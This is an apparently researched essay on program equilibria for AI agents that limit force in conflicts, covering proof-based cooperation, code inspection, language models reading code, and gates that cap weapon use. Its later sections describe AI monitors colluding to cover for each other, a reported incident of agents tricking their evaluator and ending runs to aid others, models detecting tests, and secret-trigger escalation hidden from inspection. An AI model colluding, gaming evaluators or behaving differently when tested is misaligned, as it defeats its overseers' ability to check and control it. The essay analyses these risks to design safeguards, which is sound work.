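A proof here is a chain of formal steps that a computer can check, starting from fixed axioms such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The search always finishes because it covers only proofs up to length k. If the proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, it contains no proof that an escalating program holds back. So the proof rule escalates against a program that always escalates, and each side gets 20.

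Soundness also means that the proof rule never holds back against an opponent that escalates, so its owner never gets the sucker's payoff of 0 and its opponent never gets 60. An opponent can get at most 40, by holding back in a way the search can verify. Two proof programs are therefore in equilibrium if they hold back against each other, but it is not obvious that they do.

Each program holds back only if it finds a proof that the other will hold back. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% guessed that the search would end without finding a proof. The usual reasoning is that A must prove that B proves that A proves something, and so on without end, and an endless proof cannot fit into k characters.

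The guess is wrong when k is large enough, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a proof system can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both programs stay limited.

1. By its own code, A stays limited if there is a proof that B does, and B stays limited if there is a proof that A does.
2. A proof of P can be turned into a proof about each program with a few extra lines. So if P has a proof, both searches succeed, both programs stay limited, and P is true.
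3. This reasoning uses only the text of the two programs, so the proof system can carry it out. It proves "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. Both programs find it and both stay limited.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. Logicians can build a sentence, Ψ, that refers to itself and states "if this sentence has a proof, then P is true". If Ψ had a proof, there would also be a proof that Ψ has one, because a computer can check proofs. Combining the two would give a proof of P. Step 3 established that if P has a proof, P is true. Therefore, if Ψ has a proof, P is true. This is what Ψ states, so the argument proves Ψ. Since Ψ has a proof, P is true.

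Ψ refers directly to its own proof, which avoids a regress of proofs about proofs. Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which applies to programs that must stop searching. They don't calculate how large k has to be.

The outcome depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. The reverse of the proof rule stays limited unless it can prove that the opponent escalates. It looks friendlier, since it never escalates against an opponent that holds back, but two programs that follow it escalate against each other. Because a proof that they will escalate would make both escalate, Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to require proof of cooperation instead of giving others the benefit of the doubt.

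Critch and colleagues conjectured, but couldn't prove, what happens when the proof rule plays against its mirror image. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* settles this for a particular proof system. Swapping the words "limited" and "escalate" turns each program into the other, and turns every proof in that system into an equally long proof about the swapped programs. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices. Since the proof rule never stays limited against an opponent that escalates, it escalates and the mirror rule stays limited. In our example, the cautious proof rule gets 60 and the trusting mirror rule gets 0.

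These programs are easy to misjudge. Critch and colleagues also describe a defensive program that escalates if it can prove "if I hold back, the opponent will escalate". They list as an easy exercise that this program holds back against an opponent that always holds back. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves that it escalates instead. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A proof of the statement would make the program escalate, which would make the first half false and the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so the program attacks a harmless opponent. The paper checks its results with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. A principal that wanted to bind a weapon with such a rule would need similar checking, because its engineers' intuition could well be wrong.

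The proof rule can also be slow, because searching through candidate proofs in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that a program could try a known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second, but in 2022 they still listed it as an open problem to build two such programs that halt and cooperate on an ordinary computer. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it can be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. If the opponent's program is such a network, the search may fail, and the proof rule would then escalate even if the network was going to hold back.

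This harshness gives principals a reason to put the decision to escalate in a small, plainly written program. Critch and colleagues also analyse a variant that doesn't require certainty. It looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. With q = 0.95, two of these programs both keep to the limit at least 90% of the time.

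### Which rules work together

Two rivals are unlikely to choose the same method, so it matters how the rules perform against each other. The table gives the payoff to the program in the left-hand column, with ε = 0.1 and a search long enough for the proof rule to work.

| | Exact-copy | Simulation | Proof | Always escalate | Always limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact-copy** | 40 | 24 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
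| **Simulation** | 18 | 40 | 40 | 18 | 40 |
| **Proof** | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| **Always escalate** | 20 | 24 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| **Always limited** | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The exact-copy rule escalates unless its opponent is an exact copy of itself, so it escalates even against a program that always stays limited. Against any opponent that isn't a copy, it gets the same payoffs as the program that always escalates.

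Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that a simulation program and a proof program both stay limited when they face each other. The simulation program stays limited whenever the proof program does. So a proof that the simulation program stays limited would make the proof program hold back, which would make the simulation program hold back too. Löb's theorem again guarantees that this proof exists. Barasz and colleagues found that proof programs also cooperate when they are written in different programming languages, and even when they use different axioms, provided the proof systems share enough basic reasoning. Rivals who adopted these rules could therefore use different programs, as long as each program responds to what the opponent does.

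Barasz and colleagues see one flaw in the proof rule, which is that it stays limited even against a program that always stays limited, getting 40 when it could get 60 by escalating. Their alternative, PrudentBot, stays limited only if it can prove both that the opponent stays limited with PrudentBot and that the opponent would escalate against a program that always escalates. PrudentBot stays limited with a copy of itself and with the ordinary proof rule, and it escalates against opponents that never retaliate.

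PrudentBot can also escalate against the simulation program, which holds back against an aggressor with probability ε. Oesterheld adjusted PrudentBot to accept any opponent proven to escalate against aggressors with at least a chosen probability. If that threshold is 95% and ε is 0.1, the simulation program escalates against aggressors only 90% of the time, so it fails the test and PrudentBot escalates.

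This rule is uncomfortable among armed agents, since it escalates against an opponent precisely because that opponent is harmless. Critch and colleagues suggest one reason to want it: such programs could drive unconditional cooperators out of a population, leaving less for unconditional aggressors to exploit. That argument applies to a large population whose members meet repeatedly. Two principals who want to keep one fight small have little use for it, and the plain proof rule already protects them from an aggressor.

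### Every outcome above the security level

In our example, each side's security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does, is 20. A side that escalates gets at least 20, and an opponent that escalates can keep it from getting more. An outcome is feasible if some combination of choices, including random ones, produces it. Tennenholtz used the exact-copy idea to prove that any feasible outcome that gives every side at least its security level is the result of some program equilibrium. No program equilibrium gives a side less, because that side could instead submit a program that guarantees its security level.

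Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. The older folk theorems concern repeated games, where players can punish a cheat in later rounds. Tennenholtz's version needs only one encounter, because the programs detect a deviation by reading the code before anyone acts. The program contains each side's part in the agreed outcome and the action that holds each side to its security level. It compares the opponent's text with its own, plays its part if they match, and punishes the opponent if they don't.

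*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) reaches a similar result without assuming computer programs. In its model, each side picks a commitment device, which can depend on the device the other side picks. The equilibria of a single two-player commitment game include every feasible outcome that gives each player at least their security level. Either side can also decline to commit and play the original game.

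An earlier paper, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, gives everyday examples of conditional commitments. In a contract, each party commits to do its part if the other commits too, and a shop may promise to match any competitor's price. Price matching can sustain a monopoly price, so customers pay for the sellers' cooperation. The folk theorem likewise does not rule out agreements that harm those outside the game. Two agents could reach a stable limit that spares each other's networks and shifts the damage to a neighbouring country.

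The theorem allows lopsided restraint as well as mutual restraint. In the two-choice game, B could always stay limited while A escalated half the time. A would then expect 50 and B would expect exactly its security level of 20. The limit itself can also favour one side, for example by allowing A more strikes. If such a limit gave A a 70% chance of winning and fighting still reduced each side's payoff by 10, A would expect 60 and B 20. The exact-copy rule could sustain this, because B would get no more than 20 by submitting any other program. It could also sustain any other limit that gives B a chance of winning from 30% to 70%.

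The theory doesn't predict which of these limits the two sides will choose, or whether they will end up fighting without one. Suppose A submits an exact-copy program for the limit that favours A, and B submits one for the limit that favours B. The texts differ, so both programs escalate and each side gets 20, even though both would have preferred an even limit worth 40. Incompatible commitments like these are a serious danger in their own right. Schelling's account of how people settle on an obvious choice, such as a river for a boundary or an equal share, seems more helpful here than the equilibrium theory. A published limit with equal terms would give both principals an obvious program to submit, although the stronger side might refuse to use it.

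It would help if programs could fall back from a preferred limit to a second-best one. Critch and colleagues describe a game with a third option that is more tempting and more harmful than ordinary defection. A sensible program would look for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual ordinary defection, and take the most harmful option only if both searches failed. Critch and colleagues left open how to design a bounded program that does this, because the second search has to depend on the failure of the first and they could not see how to apply the bounded version of Löb's theorem there. Until someone solves this, proof programs suit a single limit better than a series of fallback limits.

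### More than two sides

Many conflicts involve alliances, or several autonomous systems with separate owners. Tennenholtz's construction covers any number of players. Each program compares its text with every other program's, and if one player's program differs, all the others punish that player. The construction is as fragile as before, because one misplaced comment in a program now makes every other agent punish its owner.

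With three players, the simulation rule fails for a different reason. Each program has to run two others, and each of those runs two more unless it stops early. With ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 new runs on average, so the tenth layer contains about 357 runs and the total keeps growing. Cooper and colleagues considered having each program simulate one randomly chosen opponent, which would keep the chain short. But if A simulates B and B escalates, A can't determine whether B is the aggressor or is punishing C for escalating in B's own simulation, and therefore whom to punish.

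In Cooper and colleagues' remedy, the programs use one shared sequence of random numbers to choose at the outset how many imaginary rounds to simulate. Each program then runs all the players in earlier rounds and gives each a shortened copy of the sequence, so the simulation reaches the first round after a fixed number of steps. The program therefore has the full history of those rounds and can identify who escalated first. Storing results that have already been computed keeps the running time manageable. Without this storage, the same simulations repeat so often that the expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though the programs are certain to finish eventually.

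Under these conditions, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players, as long as every player gets strictly more than its security level. The players' random choices may also depend on the same draw. Without the shared sequence, the programs work in some games, such as those where each player's payoff is the sum of separate effects from each player's action, but they cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

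Cooper and colleagues show why with three pirates who have stolen 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if all cooperate. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14, but the other two can stop this by both hiring a lawyer, after which everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program runs off with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one simulation. Each of the other two sees either constant theft or none, so neither can tell that the program is choosing at random. They also use different random numbers, so one may hire a lawyer when the other doesn't, and a lone lawyer can't stop a theft. The first pirate averages more than 10.6 pieces, so peaceful sharing is not an equilibrium of these programs.

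Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that work only by simulation cannot reach every outcome in the folk theorem without shared randomness. Rival armies would therefore need a common stream of random numbers that none of them could bias, and someone would have to supply it. An earlier paper, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, also extended Oesterheld's rule to finish with more than two players, in a model where players can have private information.

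### What has to hold before any of this applies

The principals must submit their programs simultaneously, or at least neither may revise its program after seeing the other's. If one side publishes first, the game changes, and that side may be able to impose a lopsided limit. Each program must also have access to the whole of the other, including everything that affects the other's choice, and read it correctly. If B could change what its program does without A noticing, or if A misread the code, A's restraint would no longer depend on B's.

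Both sides also have to hold off attacking while the programs compute. A simulation that takes ten runs on average, or a search through millions of candidate proofs, is of little use if an attack will land in half a second. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* reduces each player's payoff according to the time its program uses, and still derives a general folk theorem. Neither that model nor the ones above lets one side attack while the other is still computing.

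The agent must also carry out the program's choice for as long as the fight lasts. Tennenholtz says that the computer running the programs need not have authority to execute the actions they select, and he assumes that the players will carry them out. Armed opponents need proof that the inspected program is the one controlling the weapons, and that a principal who starts to lose cannot replace it.

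## When the other side's code is only partly visible or badly read

The programs described so far work only if each one can see all of the other's code and read it correctly. Real opponents will seldom manage this. A principal may show only part of its program's code, or let the opponent run the program without seeing the code, and a reader can misjudge even the complete code. Restraint can survive some of these errors, and how many depends on what a side gains by cheating.

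### How often a check must catch a cheat

Suppose B submits a program that looks restrained but will escalate, and A checks the program before the fight. With probability q, A recognises the cheat and escalates too, so B gets 20. Otherwise A stays limited and B gets 60. Cheating is therefore worth 60 − 40q to B on average, while an honest program gets 40. B gains nothing by cheating once q reaches 0.5, or in the standard letters:

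q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Flagging programs by coin toss would catch half of all cheats, but it would also flag half of all honest programs, and those mistakes weaken the reason to be honest.

Suppose each side mistakes an honest program for a cheat 10% of the time, independently of the other. Two honest programs then both stay limited in 81% of fights. Only A escalates in 9%, only B in another 9%, and both do in 1%. An honest program gets 0.81 × 40 + 0.09 × 60 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 20 = 38 on average. Cheating is still worth 60 − 40q, so q must now be at least 0.55. If both sides have a false-alarm rate of f, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.5f. A coin toss has a false-alarm rate of 0.5, so it would need to catch 75% of cheats, but it catches only 50%.

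False alarms benefit the side that makes them. When A wrongly flags B's honest program, A's payoff rises from 40 to 60 and B's falls from 40 to 0. If each side does this 10% of the time, each gains 2 on average from its own mistakes and loses 4 from its opponent's. Neither has a selfish reason to fix a check that raises too many false alarms, and a side that escalated on purpose could claim to have misread the code. One remedy is for each principal to test the other's check on a set of harmless programs before the fight and reject it if it flags too many.

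The required catch rate rises with the temptation. The table keeps R at 40 and P at 20 and leaves out false alarms.

| Payoff from cheating undetected (T) | Share of cheats the check must catch |
|---|---|
| 60 | 50% |
| 100 | 75% |
| 220 | 90% |
| 420 | 95% |
| 2,020 | 99% |

In a fight over a prize of 100, T cannot exceed 70, because even an agent certain of victory loses 30 by escalating. At 70, the check would have to catch 60% of cheats. T can be far higher if a surprise escalation also destroys the opponent's means of defending everything else it owns. An inspection that is good enough for a skirmish over one network may therefore be inadequate between two states that could disarm each other.

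A side that expects to lose is also harder to deter from cheating. If B has only a 40% chance of winning within the limit, A must catch 75% of cheats to deter it.

These thresholds apply to the cheat that B would actually submit. A principal planning to cheat could write a hundred disguised programs, try them on its own copy of the check and send the one most likely to pass. A check that catches 90% of ordinary cheats might catch very few of those selected this way.

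### Programs that see only a blurred picture

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* extends the program game to cases like this. Each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief lists the programs the opponent might have submitted, with a probability for each. It may identify the right program with certainty, or be the same whatever the opponent submitted. The program works out what it would do against each candidate and stays limited if the candidates it would spare have a combined probability of at least α, its caution level.

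The proof rule, which escalates unless it can prove that the opponent will hold back, loses its protection in this setting. Suppose it assigns an 80% probability to facing a harmless program and 20% to facing an aggressor, and α is 0.7. It correctly proves that the harmless program would hold back, so it stays limited. If the opponent is the aggressor, the proof rule gets 0.

Some kinds of partial access to code are useless. Suppose that for any program a side might submit, it could find another that looks the same to its opponent but takes whichever action the side prefers. The paper proves that if this is true of both sides, reading code adds no new stable outcomes (in equilibria where neither side picks its program at random). In our example, both sides would escalate. The calculation above gives the same result. If a check can't distinguish a cheating program from an honest one that looks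 the same, it flags both equally often, so q equals f, and q can reach 0.5 + 0.5f only if the check flags every program.

If A cannot see the code of B's program and only watches how it responds to imagined attacks, B can write a program that behaves well in those tests and escalates everywhere else. Testing deters B only if the program cannot distinguish a test from a real fight. The paper connects this with evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

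The paper then simulated intermediate cases with a library of eight programs. Two always take the same action, and two are the proof rule and its mirror, which stays limited unless it can prove that the opponent escalates. The other four run the opponent against test programs and respond to the result. One, for example, runs the opponent against a program that always holds back, then copies the opponent's action. The payoffs were T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. By the formula above, a check would need to catch only a third of cheats in that game, so a less reliable check would be enough than in our example.

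With full transparency, the library has equilibria in which both sides always hold back, others in which both always escalate, and one in which they hold back together 11 times in 18. In every fully restrained equilibrium, each side uses the proof rule with a probability of at least 1/9. In the paper's simulations, where programs that earn more become more common, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in full restraint. These simulations are weaker evidence for a single fight, because two principals who meet once have no population to learn from.

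In the paper, programs confuse opponents that resemble one another, either in behaviour or in the text of their code. Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's belief removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers, so 50% transparency is equivalent to one and a half answers. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full restraint became an equilibrium.

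| Caution level α | When programs that behave alike look alike | When programs with similar code look alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

The change is abrupt. With α at 0.8 and blurring by behaviour, every equilibrium at 47% transparency is mutual escalation. At 48%, full restraint becomes possible and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual escalation, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycle without settling. Mutual escalation remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

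The percentages will not carry over to real agents, because the programs only had to consider eight possible opponents. A real opponent can write anything, including a program designed to pass for a harmless one. In the model, a given program always produces the same belief in its reader, so a disguise either always works or never does. If the reader made random mistakes, the cheat would face a gamble like the one in our example. The more general finding is that a program that requires certainty can cooperate only with complete transparency, while one that accepts some doubt can cooperate with much less but is easier to fool.

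An agent might see less than a list of candidates. In the games of similarity-based cooperation that Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues introduced in 2023, each program receives one number measuring how similar the two programs are and chooses its action based on it. A program could stay limited whenever the number is high. If a principal rewrote its program to escalate, the programs would become less similar, and the opponent would then escalate too. This requires much less disclosure than publishing code, but the number has to reflect the decision to use force. A measure that compared only text would rate the proof rule and its mirror as very similar, because swapping "limited" and "escalate" turns one into the other.

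### What a program does when its check fails

A check may also end without an answer because the code is too complicated or time runs out. The program then acts on its default. A cautious program escalates, which is a false alarm if the other side was complying, while a trusting program keeps its force limited and misses any cheating.

Suppose both sides are honest and each check fails 10% of the time. Two trusting programs get 40 each, and two cautious ones get 38 each. If A is cautious and B is trusting, A escalates in the 10% of fights where its check fails, while B always holds back, so A gets 42 and B gets 36. Each principal does better with a cautious default whatever the other chooses, yet both would be better off if both chose trusting ones, so the choice of default is a smaller Prisoner's Dilemma inside the larger one.

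If checks failed only by accident, the two principals could agree on trusting defaults and treat any other default as a breach, since each can read the other's default in its code. But if B can make A's check fail, for instance by writing code too tangled to analyse, a trusting A will hold back and B can get 60 by escalating. B would get 20 if A were cautious, because A would escalate too. A cautious default therefore gives each side a reason to write readable code.

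The paper's theorem on opposite defaults is the extreme case. The proof rule always exploits its mirror, as the previous section explained, because both searches fail and each program follows its default. The mirror, which trusts by default, searches for a proof that the proof rule escalates. The proof rule does escalate, but the mirror never finds a proof of this. The theorem holds for every search length, so a longer search would not protect the mirror.

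A program may also need to prove that another program's search will fail. Suppose B's program stays limited unless it finds a proof that its opponent is one particular program that it is written to punish. A is not that program, so B's search will fail and B will stay limited. To prove this, A has to show that no proof of up to k characters identifies it as that program, and A's own search is also limited to proofs of up to k characters.

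A failed search does not always have a proof of failure that fits within the search limit. One counterexample is a program that searches for a proof that it will escalate, stays limited if it finds one, and escalates if it doesn't.

1. If it found the proof, it would stay limited and the proof would be false. A sound proof system contains no such proof, so the search fails and the program escalates.
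2. If a proof of up to k characters could show that the search fails, it would also show that the program escalates.
3. The program would then have found that proof, which contradicts step 1.

Proving some failures therefore takes more work than the search itself. How much more is an open problem in logic, related to how long a proof a system needs to show that it has no short proof of a contradiction. For the twelve programs that the paper analysed under full transparency, the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings are settled, and the other nine depend on this problem. The thresholds in the table assume that the longer proofs do not fit within the search limit. If they do fit, full restraint still appears at high transparency, but cautious programs can also reach it in separate ranges of low transparency.

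The problem affects PrudentBot, the rule that also requires proof that its opponent would punish an aggressor. When proof length is limited, two copies hold back against each other only if this extra proof fits within the limit. Otherwise they escalate. A principal should therefore write its program so that restraint follows from something the program finds, because an opponent will have more trouble proving restraint that depends on a search finding nothing.

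### How well language models read these programs

Formal proof is practical only for very small programs. For anything larger, a principal would probably ask a language model to read the opponent's code. Earlier attempts to have programs read each other's code went badly. In a 2013 tournament described in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass 2026), programs received each other's source code, but the three best finishers ignored it and played at random.

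Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested twelve language models on 239 human-written programs that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict from the code whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the programs to check the predictions. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. To check that it wasn't relying on helpful names, they deleted the comments and replaced each strategy's name with a meaningless one, and it scored 88.0%. When they scrambled every name in the code, it scored 84.2%.

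Weaker models needed to reason step by step. Mistral Small scored 40.2% when it answered immediately and 79.7% when it reasoned first. All the models did worse on programs that make random choices, and the simulation rule is one of these.

An accuracy of 88% would be more than enough in our example if mistakes were equally common for cheats and honest programs. The check would catch 88% of cheats and wrongly flag 12% of honest programs, and the threshold would be 56%. But nobody wrote the 239 programs to fool a reader, and scrambling names is a mild disguise because it leaves the logic intact. Armed agents also face a harder question, which is how a program will treat the agent reading it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones probably score higher.

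Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which players move around a grid collecting coins. In each of ten rounds, two copies of the model saw each other's code from the previous round, wrote new programs and played them against each other. The researchers told some copies to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

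Only copies instructed to deceive often wrote feints, programs designed mainly to mislead the opponent. They also tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not earn substantially more than them. The cooperative copies mostly wrote defences and lost only moderately to the others. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations of all three types, pure payoff-maximisers took over in the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both a cooperative population and a deceptive one were stable, so competition alone would not remove the deceivers.

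These results are only somewhat encouraging about deception. The agents met ten times and could respond to a trick in the next round. Their programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first round, and soon relied more on the history of play. Two agents in one short war would have no history. Another language model, GPT-4o, identified the feints, but it could read each author's plan in plain English, which the opponents could not. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often a model catches a program written to deceive it, which is the most important question.

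Most learning agents store their strategy as millions of numbers in a neural network, which another agent cannot usefully interpret. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* therefore uses a language model to write each agent's strategy as ordinary source code. The model reads the opponent's code, writes a reply to it, and revises the reply using the results of play and automatic tests for programming errors. The paper reports that this method solved several simple coordination games and a task in which agents forage together on a grid. Agents do well in these tasks by working together, so the results are little evidence of how the method would work between enemies. There, it would search for the best reply to whatever code it read, and the best reply to a program that always holds back is to escalate.

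Glass replaced code with plain English. Each player in his game submits a short document that describes how it will treat others. One player, the dictator, has an endowment of 60 and either splits it equally or keeps it all, and its document can make this choice depend on what the other player's document contains. A language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's rule requires. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all 81 pairings of nine documents, and two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judged them again.

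GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decisions in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. These models date from 2026, so the figures are more current than the accuracy scores above. But they measure agreement, not accuracy, because a computer can't run a prose rule to produce a correct result. The nine documents contain about 500 words in total, and none misrepresents its author's intentions.

All the disagreements were over judgements about how a player treats others. One document's rule is to share nothing with anyone who is generous to selfish players, and the models differed on who counted as generous. Another's is to protect unconditional givers and punish anyone who takes from them. Both rules call for sharing with cooperators and taking from the selfish, yet players who follow them punish each other because the rules differ on how to treat a third party, the unconditional giver. In a war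 with several sides, two agents that both want restraint could escalate against each other for the same reason.

One document promised to treat the other player as that player would treat it. When two such players meet, the rule allows both sharing and taking, and the model chose sharing because it judged that sharing fit the spirit of the document. Two armed opponents would each use their own reader, and if A's reader chose restraint while B's chose escalation, A would get 0 even though both sides had applied their rules. The simulation rule avoids this by stating which action ends the chain.

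Safety filters can also stop an AI model from reading the other side's code. The filters on Claude Fable 5 blocked eight of its decisions, all involving one harmless document that they misclassified as a cybersecurity threat, and an older model had to take over. Code that controls weapons seems at least as likely to trigger such a filter, which would leave the decision to the program's default.

Glass also calculated that being misread hurts a player more than misreading does. In his game, a player who is wrongly denied a share loses about five times as much as the dictator gains by keeping it. In our example, the victim of a false alarm loses 40 and the other side gains 20. Both results favour writing a limit that any reader will understand, even if a cleverer rule would perform slightly better against perfect readers.

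### When restraint looks like collusion

A principal might object that agents holding back because they have read each other's code may be serving themselves at their principals' expense. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* presents cooperation mainly as a danger of this kind. Developers sometimes rely on one AI system to monitor another, or on two systems to expose the flaws in each other's arguments. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both are better off if neither reports than if both do, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means covering for each other. In that case, the table of transparency thresholds shows how much the systems must know about each other to collude.

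The paper cites reports on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents worked together to trick the system evaluating them, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. A defending agent in a computer network might similarly leave an intruder alone as long as the intruder avoided the machines on which the defender's performance depended.

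But principals can write the programs, or approve them before the fight. The payoffs in our example belong to the principals, who both prefer a small fight to a large one. If a principal has approved a rule that stays limited when the opponent's rule does, an agent that follows it is carrying out the principal's policy. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that code makes this kind of supervision easier, because regulators and security teams can inspect and test it, which is hard to do with the numbers inside a neural network.

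The reply is weaker when an agent writes its own program, as the language models did in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments. The principal then has to read code that a more capable system may have written, and a feint meant for the opponent could mislead the principal too. Proofs could help, because a principal can have a simple checker verify a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of machine-checked proof behind the theorems on opposite defaults and failed searches, and a reader has to trust only ten definitions and the underlying software, but those theorems concern programs a few lines long. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not attempt formal verification and consider it an open question whether code written by language models can meet that standard.

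Principals can also control what agents see of each other. A principal that wants restraint towards an enemy could publish only the program that limits force and keep the rest of its agent private. If its own agents monitor each other, it could let them see as little of one another as possible. It could also forbid its agents to respond to secret signals in an opponent's code. Glass's tournament had a rule against such handshakes. The exact-copy rule also responds to the opponent's text instead of its behaviour, but both principals know about that signal because they chose the file.

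## Showing that the inspected code is what controls the force

Reading an opponent's program is useful only if that program controls the opponent's weapons. An armed principal therefore has to check that the program keeps force within the limit, that the opponent's weapon is running it, that it will stay in place until the fight ends, and that it governs everything the opponent can attack with. A principal that wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest check. In our example, A has to catch at least half of all cheats to deter them, so if A could verify B's declared drones perfectly but would spot hidden ones only 40% of the time, B would gain by hiding drones.

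### Proving that a program keeps the limit

Testing covers only the situations somebody thought to try, while a formal proof covers every situation that its model of the program allows. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to control agents built on large language models, describes several kinds of check. A model checker turns an agent's plan into a finite set of states and checks whether a rule holds in all of them. In theorem proving, a person or machine writes a formal proof that the program's code obeys the rule. Developers also ask a second language model to criticise the plan, which may catch mistakes but doesn't prove that the plan obeys the rule.

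The mathematician Henry Rice published a proof in 1953 that no general method can decide, from a program's text, whether it will ever take a given action. An inspector can work around this limit by accepting only code in a restricted form, for example with no open-ended loops, and treating anything else as a refusal to be inspected. An owner that wants others to believe it then has to write code whose behavior can be proved.

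### Why neural networks resist inspection

The part of an agent that plans attacks will probably be a large neural network, and nobody can yet prove much about those. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call the workings of such networks "effectively opaque" to human observers and say that nobody can predict with any certainty how one would act in situations unlike its training.

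AI agents might still be able to read each other better than people can, but this seemed more likely when researchers expected advanced AI to rest on a few clear principles, with its goals written down in compact form. Training instead produces billions of numbers that no one designed individually. Two separately trained networks may also have less in common than two people, whose shared evolutionary history helps them judge each other. Dividing a network into separate modules would help only if the modules were independent, because a harmless-looking module can still serve a plan made elsewhere. Even a perfect reading of a network would not reveal what it had already set in motion.

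Instead of trying to understand B's network, A could run a copy of it in simulated battles where escalation would be advantageous, but such tests miss rare triggers. If a network escalates in one situation in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of finding nothing. The network might also detect that it is being tested, and its owner could tie escalation to a secret password that no random test would include.

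Another reply is that inspectors have unusually good access to a neural network. They would have its wiring and the strength of every connection, and could run it as often as they liked. Biologists have mapped the wiring of a small roundworm's 302 nerve cells, but not the strength of every connection, and still cannot fully predict its behaviour. Interpretability research uses this access to translate a network's internal activity into concepts people can follow. Perhaps an advanced AI system will find it easier to expose another network's intentions than to hide its own. If so, a principal could commit to using one fixed network, and the inspector would not need to judge what the principal might build later.

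The disagreement is about whether detection will outpace concealment, and nobody has shown that it will. A more capable agent could probably hide things from a less capable inspector. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, judge that interpretability is not yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept. The evidence would also have to convince enemies, who would be harder to satisfy than experts.

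### A small gate between the planner and the weapon

An agent's owner can avoid most of this problem by leaving the planner opaque and putting a small program between it and the weapon. The planner may reason however it likes, but every use of force has to pass through the gate. A gate for a limit of 40 strikes could look like this:

```
GATE RULE
when the planner asks for a strike:
    if the target is inside the agreed area
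    and the agreed end time has not passed
    and the count is below 40:
        add 1 to the count
        release the weapon
    otherwise:
        refuse
```

A short proof shows that the gate never allows more than 40 strikes. The count starts at 0. If it is at most 40 before a request, it is at most 40 afterwards, because a refusal leaves it unchanged and the gate approves a request only when the count is 39 or less. This holds however many requests the planner makes and whatever its reasons, so the inspector doesn't need to know anything about the planner.

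Even this program could exceed its limit of 40 strikes. If two requests arrived together, each might read a count of 39, and both strikes would go ahead. The program must therefore check and raise the count in a single step, and the proof must allow for overlapping requests. The count must also be kept through a restart, or the owner could reset it by switching the weapon off. Several drones could share one allowance only if they stayed in contact, which an enemy could prevent by jamming. Giving four drones ten strikes each would be simpler, but if one were lost early, its unused strikes would be lost too.

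Researchers are already building gates of this kind for AI agents that do office work and use software tools. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model proposes an action and a separate, fully predictable program decides whether to allow it. The program reads only a short record with a fixed set of fields, so the number of cases to verify is finite. It doesn't read the model's whole history, which may contain instructions that an attacker planted on a web page.

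*Tether* (2026) describes a larger example with 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. Among other things, the rules have to keep secret data away from an agent. A language model looks for a proof that they do, and the proof-checking software Lean confirms the proof, which covers sequences of actions of any length. The paper still calls writing a realistic set of rules tedious and error-prone. *Soteria* (2026) has a mode in which an agent can carry out only fully verified plans. In one of its examples, a model tries to skip a required check, the guard blocks the action and lists the permitted ones, and the model corrects itself.

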